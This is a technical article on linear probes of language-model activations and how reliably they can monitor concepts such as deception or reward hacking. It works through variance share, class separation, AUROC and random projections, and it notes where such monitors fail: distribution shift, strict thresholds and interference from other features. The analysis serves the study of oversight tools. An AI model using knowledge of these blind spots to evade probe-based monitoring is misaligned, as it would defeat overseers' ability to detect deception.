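# How much low-dimensional linear projections of neural activations retain, and whether they can monitor a concept

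## Activations, projections and probes

Linear probing is a method for detecting a concept in the internal state of a neural network. A researcher records that state on many inputs, labels each input according to whether the concept is present, and fits a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that separates the two groups. The weighted sum can then monitor the network as it runs, scoring each new input and raising an alarm when the score is high. The concept might be the truth of a statement, deception, or reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards instead of doing the task).

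Such a monitor takes almost no compute to run, because it reduces thousands of numbers to one. That reduction also discards most of what the network computed at that point, and it is not obvious how much the loss matters for detection.

### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token or input, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token's vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and this running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability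 research, write the rule for layer ℓ in a form that, normalisation steps aside, amounts to

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream at any layer therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Most probes take it as input for that reason.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the residual stream's width at hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. If the stream is counted once per layer, a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers. Probing studies usually keep a small part of this data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026)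 used only the vector at the final token, one layer at a time, because attention lets that position gather information from the whole statement.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special. If we rotated the whole space and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically but have completely different coordinates. Directions, which are combinations of coordinates, are therefore more natural to study.

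### Projection and the variance share

Let x be an activation with d coordinates, after subtracting the mean activation of the dataset, and let q be a direction, meaning a vector of length one. The projection of x onto q is described by the single number

q·x = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + q_d x_d.

Multiplying q by this number gives the part of x that lies along q. Subtracting that part from x leaves a remainder at right angles to q.

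The activation x = (3, 1, 2) has a projection of 4/√2, or about 2.83, onto the direction q = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The part of x along q is (2, 2, 0), and the remainder is (1, −1, 2). The activation (5, −1, −7) also has a projection of 4/√2. Anything that reads only the projection onto q cannot tell the two activations apart, however much they differ in other directions. Wu and Pillow (2025) make the same point about brains in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, using an example in which three input neurons drive one output neuron. The output depends on the inputs' position along one line, and changes at right angles to that line don't affect it.

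Projecting onto k directions repeats the same calculation for each direction. The directions form the columns of a matrix Q and are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Then Qᵀx is a list of k numbers, one per direction. The directions span the retained subspace. The projection discards the complement, which consists of all directions at right angles to that subspace and has d − k dimensions. For one direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the complement has 4,095 dimensions.

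Counting dimensions says little about size, because activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The variance share corrects for this. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations on some dataset: its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, so trace(Σ) is the total variance. The share that lies in the retained subspace is

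variance share = trace(QᵀΣQ) / trace(Σ).

Suppose that activations have three coordinates, with this covariance matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The total variance is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Keeping only x₁ retains 4, or 40%. Keeping only the projection onto q = (1, 1, 0)/√2 retains (4 + 4 + 2·3)/2 = 7, or 70%, because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together. The variance along (1, −1, 0)/√2, which measures the difference between x₁ and x₂, is only (4 + 4 − 2·3)/2 = 1, or 10%. The third coordinate accounts for the remaining 20%.

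These three directions are the principal components of the example. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. They are the eigenvectors of Σ. For any k, the first k principal components hold the largest variance share that k directions can hold, which here is 90% for k = 2.

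A subspace's share of the variance should be compared with that of a random subspace of the same dimension k, which holds k/d on average. For one direction in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.024%. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use this baseline with the same trace formula, although their matrix describes the gradients of the model's training loss, not the activations. They report the number of doublings from the random share to the observed one. By that measure, a direction with 1% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional stream is far from negligible, because it holds about 41 times the share of a random direction, or a little over five doublings.

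The share of variance along a direction also depends on the dataset. Rotating the coordinates leaves it unchanged, but a new set of prompts gives a new Σ, so the same direction can have a larger or smaller share.

### Getting a direction for a concept

Principal component analysis uses activations without labels, so its components need not correspond to any particular concept. To find a direction for truth or deception, researchers need examples with and without that concept.

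The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives the difference-of-means direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a minimal version, in which subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a gender direction. With hundreds of examples in each group, much of what is peculiar to single examples averages out, but any other systematic difference between the groups remains. For example, if the false statements in a dataset are mostly longer than the true ones, the direction will partly measure length.

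Logistic regression is the other common recipe. It looks for weights w such that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

comes close to 1 on examples with the concept and close to 0 on the others. The weights w give the direction. The two recipes often disagree, because logistic regression can exploit the way coordinates vary together. If the concept shifts x₁ only, but x₁ and x₂ share the same noise, the difference of means ignores x₂, whereas logistic regression can give x₂ a negative weight and cancel some of the noise.

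A probe can fit its training set without detecting the concept. Poulis and colleagues, for example, fitted 4,096 weights to 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". With more weights than examples, a weighted sum can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. They penalised large weights and scored the probe on 478 statements it had not seen. A probe may still do well on unseen statements by memorising labels for particular words that recur in them. Wang and colleagues therefore use a method from Hewitt and Liang, training a second probe on a control task in which each word type gets a random label. They count only the margin by which the real probe beats the control.

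Both recipes produce a linear probe, a classifier or regression that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. A one-direction probe in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, generally all non-zero, so its single output number depends on every coordinate. Keeping one direction therefore differs from keeping one coordinate. A probe that distinguishes C classes uses at most C − 1 directions, and Wang and colleagues use these directions to define the subspace of a concept such as part of speech.

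### From a score to an alarm

A monitor usually turns a probe's score into a decision by flagging any input that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the concept that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of cases without the concept that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either.

Suppose three deceptive answers score 4, 3 and 1, and three honest ones score 2, 0 and −1. A threshold of 2.5 flags two of the three deceptive answers and no honest ones. A threshold of 0.5 flags all three deceptive answers and one honest one, a false positive rate of one third.

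AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (ties count as half). In the example, the positive scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes well but ranks negatives above positives.

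AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it requires no choice of threshold. A deployed monitor does need a threshold, and AUROC can mislead in that setting because it averages over all of them. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms a day, so only the part of the ROC curve at very low false positive rates matters in practice. Two probes with equal AUROC may differ greatly in that region. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, even though a threshold chosen beforehand would then flag far too many requests.

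### The hypothesis behind single directions

A concept is not guaranteed to have a direction. The linear representation hypothesis, in the informal version given by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, is that networks represent high-level concepts linearly, as directions in some representation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses.

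*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. A feature is, roughly, any property of the input that the network represents. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and success with one feature, model or layer does not carry over to the next. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where probe accuracy depended on how the researchers defined the concept. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached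 99%.

Storing a feature along a direction is also not the same as being able to read it with a linear probe. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as two claims. In their model an activation is a sum of feature directions a₁, a₂, …, each multiplied by the strength z of its feature. A probe b for feature 1 then outputs

b·x = z₁(b·a₁) + z₂(b·a₂) + z₃(b·a₃) + …

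The first term is the signal, and the others are interference. To keep the interference small, b should be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features, but it doesn't have to point along a₁. The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore differ from the direction in which the network stores it.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Interference is then hard to avoid, because each active feature has a small component along the directions of many others, but it is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes can still recover m features, with at most s of them active together, to any fixed accuracy if the number of dimensions is of the order of s² log m. For a given s, the number of readable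 features can thus grow exponentially with width. But a probe that works well when few features are active can become noisy on inputs that activate many.

### Variance, information and reliability

How much a projection keeps can mean three different things. One is how much variance it keeps, which the trace formula gives exactly for a given dataset, without reference to any concept. Even a high share of a concept's own variation has limited meaning, because a subspace can hold much of that variation simply by holding much of the variation overall. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures how much of the difference between a model's activations for different languages falls inside a small subspace, and finds that principal components computed without language labels already capture a substantial part.

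A projection can also be judged by how much information about the concept it keeps. One can measure this by training one probe on the full activation and another on the projection alone, then comparing how well they detect the concept on held-out examples. The result can differ sharply from the variance share, since a concept may lie along a direction in which activations hardly vary, like the 10% direction in the three-coordinate example.

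Held-out examples from the training dataset cannot establish whether a monitor built on the projection will stay reliable, because a monitor in use faces distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained the probe and the data on which it runs. Operators usually rely on a fixed probe, whose direction does not change after training even if the inputs or the model do. If a fixed probe fails, the concept may still be readable along another direction, which a refitted probe, trained on fresh labelled activations, would find. Meanwhile, the fixed probe would keep producing scores, and operators could not tell from the scores alone that it had stopped tracking the concept.

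## What the mathematics says about variance and detection

The simplest statistical model of probing shows that the amount of variance a projection keeps does not determine how detectable a concept remains. In this model, activations with and without the concept form two clouds of the same shape around different centres. The model gives an exact formula for how well the best linear probe can separate the clouds, and for how much of that separation remains after a projection.

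### The separation available to a linear probe

Let Δ be the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. Let Σ now be the covariance of the activations within each class, which the model takes to be the same for both. (The matrix in the variance share was the covariance of all activations pooled.) A probe with weights w gives each activation the score w·x. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The class separation d′ is the gap in units of the spread:

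d′(w) = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw).

Doubling w doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so only the direction of w matters. To find the best direction, we can rescale the space until the within-class noise has variance one in every direction. In symbols, let u = Σ^(1/2)w and v = Σ^(−1/2)Δ. The ratio becomes u·v/|u|, which is the length of v's projection onto u. This is greatest when u points along v, where it equals the length of v. The best linear probe therefore has

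d′² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, the formula reduces to a sum over coordinates:

d′² = Δ₁²/σ₁² + Δ₂²/σ₂² + … + Δ_d²/σ_d².

Each coordinate contributes its squared gap divided by its within-class variance. For a given gap, then, more variance means worse detection.

Turning d′ into an AUROC requires an assumption about the shape of the clouds, and the usual one is that they are Gaussian. Take the score of one random positive example and subtract the score of one random negative example, measuring both in units of the within-class spread. The result is Gaussian with mean d′ and variance 2, because the variances of the two scores add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

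AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove that this is the highest AUROC that any score can reach on such data, linear or not. The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities. When both classes have the same covariance, the quadratic terms in that ratio cancel and leave a weighted sum with the weights Σ⁻¹Δ.

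The conversion also works backwards. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives a separation index equal to √2 times the z-score of the area under the curve, so an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of 1.81 and an AUROC of 0.99 to 3.29. The same Gaussian model gives the true positive rate at any false positive rate:

| d′ | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
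|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

When d′ falls from 4 to 3, the AUROC drops by only 0.015, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of positives that the monitor misses triples, from 18% to 54%. A projection that barely changes the AUROC can therefore make a monitor with a strict threshold miss many more positives.

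### What a projection can lose

Projecting onto the k columns of Q turns the gap into QᵀΔ and the within-class covariance into QᵀΣQ. The same formula then gives the separation that remains:

d′² after projection = (QᵀΔ)ᵀ(QᵀΣQ)⁻¹(QᵀΔ).

The d′² after projection can't exceed the original d′². A probe with weights v on the k projected numbers gives exactly the same scores as a probe with weights Qv on the full activation, so projecting adds no new linear probes.

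The data processing inequality extends this to readers of any kind. Let Y be the label and let z be any quantity computed from the activation x alone, such as a projection. The mutual information I(Y; x) measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality states that

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; x).

Since x determines z, knowing both gives no more information about Y than knowing x alone, so I(Y; x, z) = I(Y; x). The information in the pair also equals I(Y; z) plus whatever x adds once z is known, which is never negative. Therefore, I(Y; z) cannot exceed I(Y; x). No later processing of z, even by a large neural network, can restore information about Y that the projection removed.

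The two sides are equal when x adds nothing about Y once z is known. In the Gaussian model with equal covariances, the single number ΔᵀΣ⁻¹x meets this condition. One well-chosen direction in a 4,096-dimensional space can thus keep all the information about one concept while discarding nearly everything else about the input.

The variance share does not appear in these formulas, and an example with two uncorrelated coordinates shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 100 and the same mean in both classes. The second has variance 1 within each class, and its class means differ by 3. If the classes are equally common, each class mean lies 1.5 from the overall mean, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the second coordinate's variance and brings it to 3.25. The total variance is then 100 + 3.25 = 103.25.

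| Kept coordinate | Variance share | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96.9% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second | 3.1% | 3 | 0.98 |

The first principal component is the first coordinate, so an analyst who kept only that component would retain 97% of the variance and lose the concept completely. If the gap of 3 were in the first coordinate instead, d′ would be only 3/10 and the AUROC would be 0.58.

A direction's usefulness depends on what fraction of its own variance comes from the difference between the classes, not on how much variance the other directions have. For balanced classes, that fraction is d′²/(d′² + 4), which is 69% for the second coordinate.

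The variance share also depends on how many examples contain the concept, even when the concept is equally easy to detect. If only one input in a thousand has the concept, the gap adds about 0.009 to the second coordinate's variance, compared with 2.25 before. The coordinate's share falls from 3.1% to 1.0%, but d′ is still 3 and the AUROC is still 0.98. Probe training sets are often balanced, but deployed monitors mostly look for rare events, so a share measured on a training set may be a poor guide to deployment.

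Recordings from brains show the same effect. Heller and David (2022), in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, recorded 52 neurons in the auditory cortex of a ferret that heard each sound in a set 50 times. They compared several ways of reducing the dimensionality of these responses before computing d′², a measure of how well the neurons separated two sounds. Using the top two principal components of the single-trial responses understated d′², because variation between repeats of the same sound dominated those components. Projections that kept the difference between the mean responses to the two sounds did better.

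### Directions that carry no signal of their own

When noise is correlated, a projection can keep every direction along which the class means differ and still lose information that helps separate the classes. Take two Gaussian coordinates with variance 1 within each class and a within-class correlation of 0.9, and let the class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate only. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it gives an AUROC of 0.5. The first alone has d′ = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. Together they reach d′ ≈ 4.6 and an AUROC of about 0.999, because the second coordinate can be used to cancel much of the noise in the first.

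The best probe on both coordinates has weights proportional to (1, −0.9). Its score x₁ − 0.9x₂ still has a gap of 2, but its variance within each class is

1 + 0.81 − 2(0.9)(0.9) = 0.19.

So d′² = 4/0.19 ≈ 21, which gives a d′ of 4.6 and an AUROC above 0.999. Most of the noise in the first coordinate also appears in the second, so subtracting it leaves a much cleaner signal. Discarding the second coordinate reduces d′ by more than half, even though the projection keeps the whole gap between the means.

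The same correlation has the opposite effect when the gap appears in both coordinates. With a gap of 2 in each, noise that moves both coordinates together looks like the signal, and d′² is only 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2. The AUROC is 0.93, against 0.92 for either coordinate alone, so discarding one of them barely reduces the AUROC. Whether a direction matters therefore depends on how its noise aligns with the gap, which can't be determined from its variance or its own class difference.

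A probe also has to use the correlation to benefit from it. In the example with a gap in the first coordinate only, a difference-of-means probe ignores the second coordinate and gets an AUROC of 0.92 even with the full activation. If the gaps are 2 and 0.5, the same kind of probe on both coordinates has a d′ of 1.73, lower than the 2.0 from the first coordinate alone, while the best probe reaches 3.6. *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes* studies this kind of failure in retinal cells, using a similar two-neuron model. In those cells, decoding that assumed independent noise often failed, particularly in dim light.

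Heller and David's ferret recordings contain both situations. When the task was to detect a faint tone in noise, the neurons' shared variability partly lined up with the small difference between the mean responses. Projecting onto that difference alone underestimated d′², and adding the largest direction of shared noise improved the estimate. The shared variability did not line up with the difference between the mean responses when the task was to tell apart two sounds of clearly different frequency, and adding the extra direction had little effect.

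### Why a probe's weights are not the concept's direction

Noise cancelling also means we can't read a probe's weights as a description of where a concept is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem for brain scans, where researchers had often taken large classifier weights as evidence that a brain region was involved in a task. They distinguish two vectors, the *filter*, which holds the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, and the *pattern*, which describes how the measurements change when the signal changes.

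Their simplest example has one channel that records a signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, and a second channel that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The filter is (1, −1), with weights of equal size on both channels, but the pattern is (1, 0), because changing the signal affects only the first channel.

In a second example, with Gaussian noise, the channel without any signal gets the larger weight. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the within-class covariance is

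| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the gap (3, 0) by the inverse of this matrix gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel counts twice as much as the first. The filter and the pattern are 63 degrees apart. The second channel holds just 4% of the total variance in balanced data, and the class means are equal on it. Dropping it would keep 96% of the variance and the entire gap but lower d′ from 4.6 to 3.0. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would then miss about 26% of positives instead of about 1%.

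Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover a pattern from a filter. For a single probe, multiplying the weights by the pooled covariance of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. For the best probe, w = Σ⁻¹Δ, this gives a multiple of Δ, the difference-of-means direction. The two common methods for finding a concept direction therefore differ in that the difference of means estimates the direction along which the activation moves when the concept is present, while a well-fitted logistic regression approximates the direction that detects the concept best. The two directions coincide when the within-class noise is equally strong in all directions. When data is limited, a regression without a penalty on large weights can also give too much weight to directions with very little variance.

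The filter is the right vector for a monitor that only needs good scores, but not for finding where in the activation a concept is stored. For the same reason, two probes with very different weights may be detecting the same thing.

### Random projections

Random projections choose their directions without looking at the data, yet they have a reputation for preserving a surprising amount, mainly because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, a suitably rescaled random projection into k dimensions will, with high probability, change every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that k is at least of the order of log n/ε². The required k doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions.

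The constants matter at the widths of real models. One standard version of the lemma requires

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For 10,000 activations and a tolerance of 50%, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound is about 440 dimensions. For a tolerance of 10%, it is about 7,900, which is more than the 4,096 dimensions that Llama-3.1-8B has.

Even when the lemma applies, it guarantees only that the projection roughly preserves distances, and class separation can still disappear. Suppose the within-class noise has variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions and the class means are 4 apart, so that d′ = 4 and the best probe has an AUROC of 0.998. The average squared distance between two activations is 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 if they come from the same class and 8,192 + 16 = 8,208 if they come from different classes. The concept changes the squared distance by 0.2%, so a map that preserves distances to within 10%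 can lose the concept entirely.

The loss is easy to calculate. A random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, including Δ. The noise in each retained direction still has variance 1, because it was equally strong everywhere. So the projection keeps on average

d′² after projection = (k/d) × d′².

With d = 4,096, k = 64 and d′ = 4, the squared separation after projection is 16/64 = 0.25, so d′ falls to 0.5. The AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.64, and most random subspaces give a value between 0.61 and 0.66. Keeping an AUROC of 0.90 would take about 840 random directions. The single direction w = Σ⁻¹Δ would keep all of the original separation.

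Random projections do work well when the data has a favourable structure. *Approximation and generalization properties of the random projection classification method* (2021) analyses a classifier that projects data onto one random line and applies a threshold. It cites an earlier result that a random linear separator is likely to separate two classes well if the margin between them is large. A large margin is an empty gap between the classes that is wide relative to the spread of the data as a whole, which is a much stronger condition than a high d′. In the example above, the means are 4 apart, but a typical activation lies √4,096 = 64 from its own class mean.

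Sparse signals, which have only a few non-zero components, are another favourable case. *Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements* (Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues, 2010) describes how a small number of random projections can be enough to recover such a signal. Noise spread over all 4,096 directions isn't sparse.

In trained networks the noise is not equally strong in all directions, so the k/d rule need not hold. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) tested this on one of their networks, which estimates which way surfaces in a photograph are facing. They projected its 128-dimensional representation onto 256 fixed random directions, one at a time, and correlated each projection with the size of the finished network's error at the same pixel. The average squared correlation rose from 1.8% before training to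 2.6% at the end. If all 128 directions had equal variance, the average could not exceed 1/128, or 0.8%, however well the full representation predicted the error. The excess suggests that information about the error lies partly in high-variance directions, which a random projection picks up more strongly.

Unequal noise can also make random directions worse. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, a direction halfway between the two coordinates has d′ = 0.3 and an AUROC of 0.58, because most of the noise along it comes from the noisier coordinate. If both coordinates had a noise variance of 1, the same direction would have an AUROC of 0.93.

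### How many features fit, and what they do to one reading

Much of the noise in a probe's score may be interference from other features. Garg and colleagues show that on the order of s² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read m features when at most s are active at once.

The s² comes from the worst case. Suppose each probe overlaps with every other feature's direction by at most μ. If s other features are active at full strength and all their overlaps have the same sign, the interference can reach sμ. Keeping this below a tolerance ε requires μ < ε/s. Random directions satisfy that only if the number of dimensions is of the order of log m/μ², which is s² log m/ε². Suppose the width is 4,096, a million features are each either 0 or 1, and a probe may be off by up to 0.5. With the constant from Garg and colleagues' proof, the construction then guarantees correct readings with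 up to four features active at once. More may well be possible, because the guarantee covers even the worst combination of active features.

Garg and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is nearly unavoidable for linear probes, which need at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(m/s) dimensions. Their proof uses the table of overlaps between every probe and every feature direction. In a low-dimensional space, the off-diagonal entries can't all be close to zero, and the proof shows that some probe must overlap noticeably with many features at once. The bound also applies when the probe only has to answer yes or no, and adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help. A nonlinear decoder can work with about s log(m/s) dimensions. Doubling the number of active features, s, therefore roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need but roughly doubles the width that the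 best nonlinear decoder needs.

Interference is smaller on a typical input than in the worst case, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by around 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. If s other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about √(s/d). A feature of strength 1 therefore has a d′ of about √(d/s).

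| Dimensions | Other active features | Interference (standard deviation) | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | 6.4 | above 0.999 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 100 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

The last row is a random projection of the first, and gives another way to see the k/d rule. The features are still present after the projection, but they overlap eight times as much.

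Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) also argue, in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, that a language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so tokens have to share directions, and that this sharing causes interference only when the features occur together. This is a reason to check which features co-occur when building a monitor. If a deception probe has an overlap of 0.3 with a feature for fictional dialogue, and that feature reaches strength 3 in stories, every story gets an extra 0.9 on its deception score. The error is systematic, so it doesn't average out over many inputs. It is a steady source of false positives on stories, and a test set without stories would not reveal it.

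Garg and colleagues also show that features don't have to be stored at right angles to each other for interference to stay low. In their model, the storage directions of different features can nearly coincide while each feature's probe is almost at right angles to that feature's storage direction. But these arrangements need long vectors. If all probe and storage vectors have length close to one and the readings are accurate, each probe has to point nearly along its own feature's storage direction.

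### Where real activations depart from the model

The d′ formula requires equal covariances, and converting d′ to AUROC also requires Gaussian scores. When the covariances differ, a nonlinear probe can detect a concept that no linear probe can. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 in both classes, but variance 1 without the concept and 9 with it. Any linear score gives an AUROC of 0.5, but the square of the coordinate gives 0.80, because values far from 0 are more likely when the concept is present. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) covers the general case of two Gaussian classes with different covariances, where the best quadratic score has a higher ROC curve than the best linear one.

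Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that two linear methods for removing an unwanted concept in an image model could leave information about it in the covariance, where a quadratic reader recovered it. Concepts can also be encoded in other nonlinear ways. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage to divide numbers modulo 97. The output stage reached about 95% accuracy, but in runs where the model hadn't arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. A low linear d′ is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

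Non-Gaussian scores mainly cause trouble at strict thresholds. For example, if a probe has d′ = 4 and 1% of harmless inputs have the same score distribution as the positives, the AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate drops from 82% to 10%, because the threshold has to rise until it excludes nine tenths of those harmless inputs, which also excludes nine tenths of the positives.

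The formula also uses the true Δ and Σ, which a researcher can only estimate. For 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With the 1,116 training statements that Poulis and colleagues used, the estimated matrix would have no inverse, so the best weights can't be computed without some penalty or simplification. Estimation was also difficult in Heller and David's much smaller simulations, where the error in estimating a true covariance of 0.04 between two neurons was about 0.14, even with more than 100 samples. For simulated populations of 100 neurons, decoders that used all the dimensions overfitted and did poorly on new data unless they had many samples. Reducing the data to the mean difference and one to three noise directions gave much better results from few samples.

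A projection can therefore improve a trained probe without violating the data processing inequality. The inequality limits the best possible probe, and a probe trained on limited data may perform far below that limit. Discarding directions can lower the limit but also bring the trained probe closer to it.

Finally, the best weights for one covariance may not be the best for another. The probe x₁ − 0.9x₂ from the earlier example cancels noise with a correlation of 0.9 and has an AUROC above 0.999. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated in new inputs, subtracting 0.9x₂ adds noise instead of removing it, and the AUROC falls to 0.85. If the correlation reverses to −0.9, the AUROC is 0.78. In both cases the concept still shifts x₁ by 2, and a probe that used only x₁ would still have an AUROC of 0.92. Noise cancelling makes a probe more accurate on data like its training data, but also makes it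 dependent on correlations that may have nothing to do with the concept. The covariance also determines how closely the scores of two probes agree, so the angle between their weights can be a poor guide to that agreement.

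## How much variance a few directions keep in real models

In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that a linear probe learns for the truth of a statement accounts for between 0.49% and 29.3% of the variance in layer 25 activations, depending on the kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues measured this share separately for each of nine sets of true and false statements, using only the final-token activations. The statements in a set share a template and all end in a full stop, so their activations vary much less than activations on ordinary text would.

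### Truth directions on nine narrow datasets

For each set, Poulis and colleagues also found which direction orthogonal to the truth direction has the most variance. The last column below compares the truth direction's share of the variance with that of a random direction, which averages 0.024%.

| Statements | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles | Both | Truth direction ÷ random direction |
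|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.01% | 29.25% | 46.26% | 697 |
| A city is not in a country | 13.62% | 8.51% | 22.13% | 558 |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% | 47.76% | 1,200 |
| Count of cities in a country, from a list of two | 3.28% | 11.63% | 14.92% | 134 |
| The same, from a list of five | 1.12% | 42.63% | 43.74% | 46 |
| Counts for two countries, from a list of six | 1.06% | 34.75% | 35.82% | 43 |
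| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% | 33.57% | 41 |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% | 36.62% | 27 |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% | 28.66% | 20 |
| Mean | 7.51% | 26.88% | 34.39% | 308 |

A direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to how well its probe works. Correct and incorrect one-step sums separate clearly along a direction with 1.01% of the variance. The direction for counting in a list of five cities has slightly more, 1.12%, but true and false statements overlap heavily along it, and the probe's AUROC is only 0.82. The probes for two joined facts and for a list of two cities both come close to an AUROC of 1, although one direction has nine times the share of the other. This is expected, because the formulas for class separation do not include the variance share.

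Adding the second direction raises the average share of variance kept from 7.5% to 34%, but that direction was chosen only for its variance. In the five-city set, it holds 42.63% of the variance, and the two classes still look almost the same when plotted on both directions.

Part of each direction's share of the variance comes from the design of the dataset. Half the statements in every set are true, so truth is one of the main things that varies. If the probe for simple city facts has a d′ of 4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998, then the gap between true and false statements produces 80% of the variance along its direction. Without that gap, its share of the total variance would fall from 17% to about 4%. That is still about 160 times the share of a random direction, so activations also vary a fair amount along this direction among statements that are all true or all false.

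The shares also describe the probe's weights, not the direction in which activations move when a statement is true. Logistic regression tends to put little weight on noisy directions, so the difference-of-means direction for the same statements could hold a larger share.

Some earlier studies of truth directions chose which layer to probe with a related measure, the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them, added up over all coordinates. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. It has a further weakness as a guide to detection. With balanced classes of the same shape, it equals

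|Δ|² / (4 × trace(Σ)),

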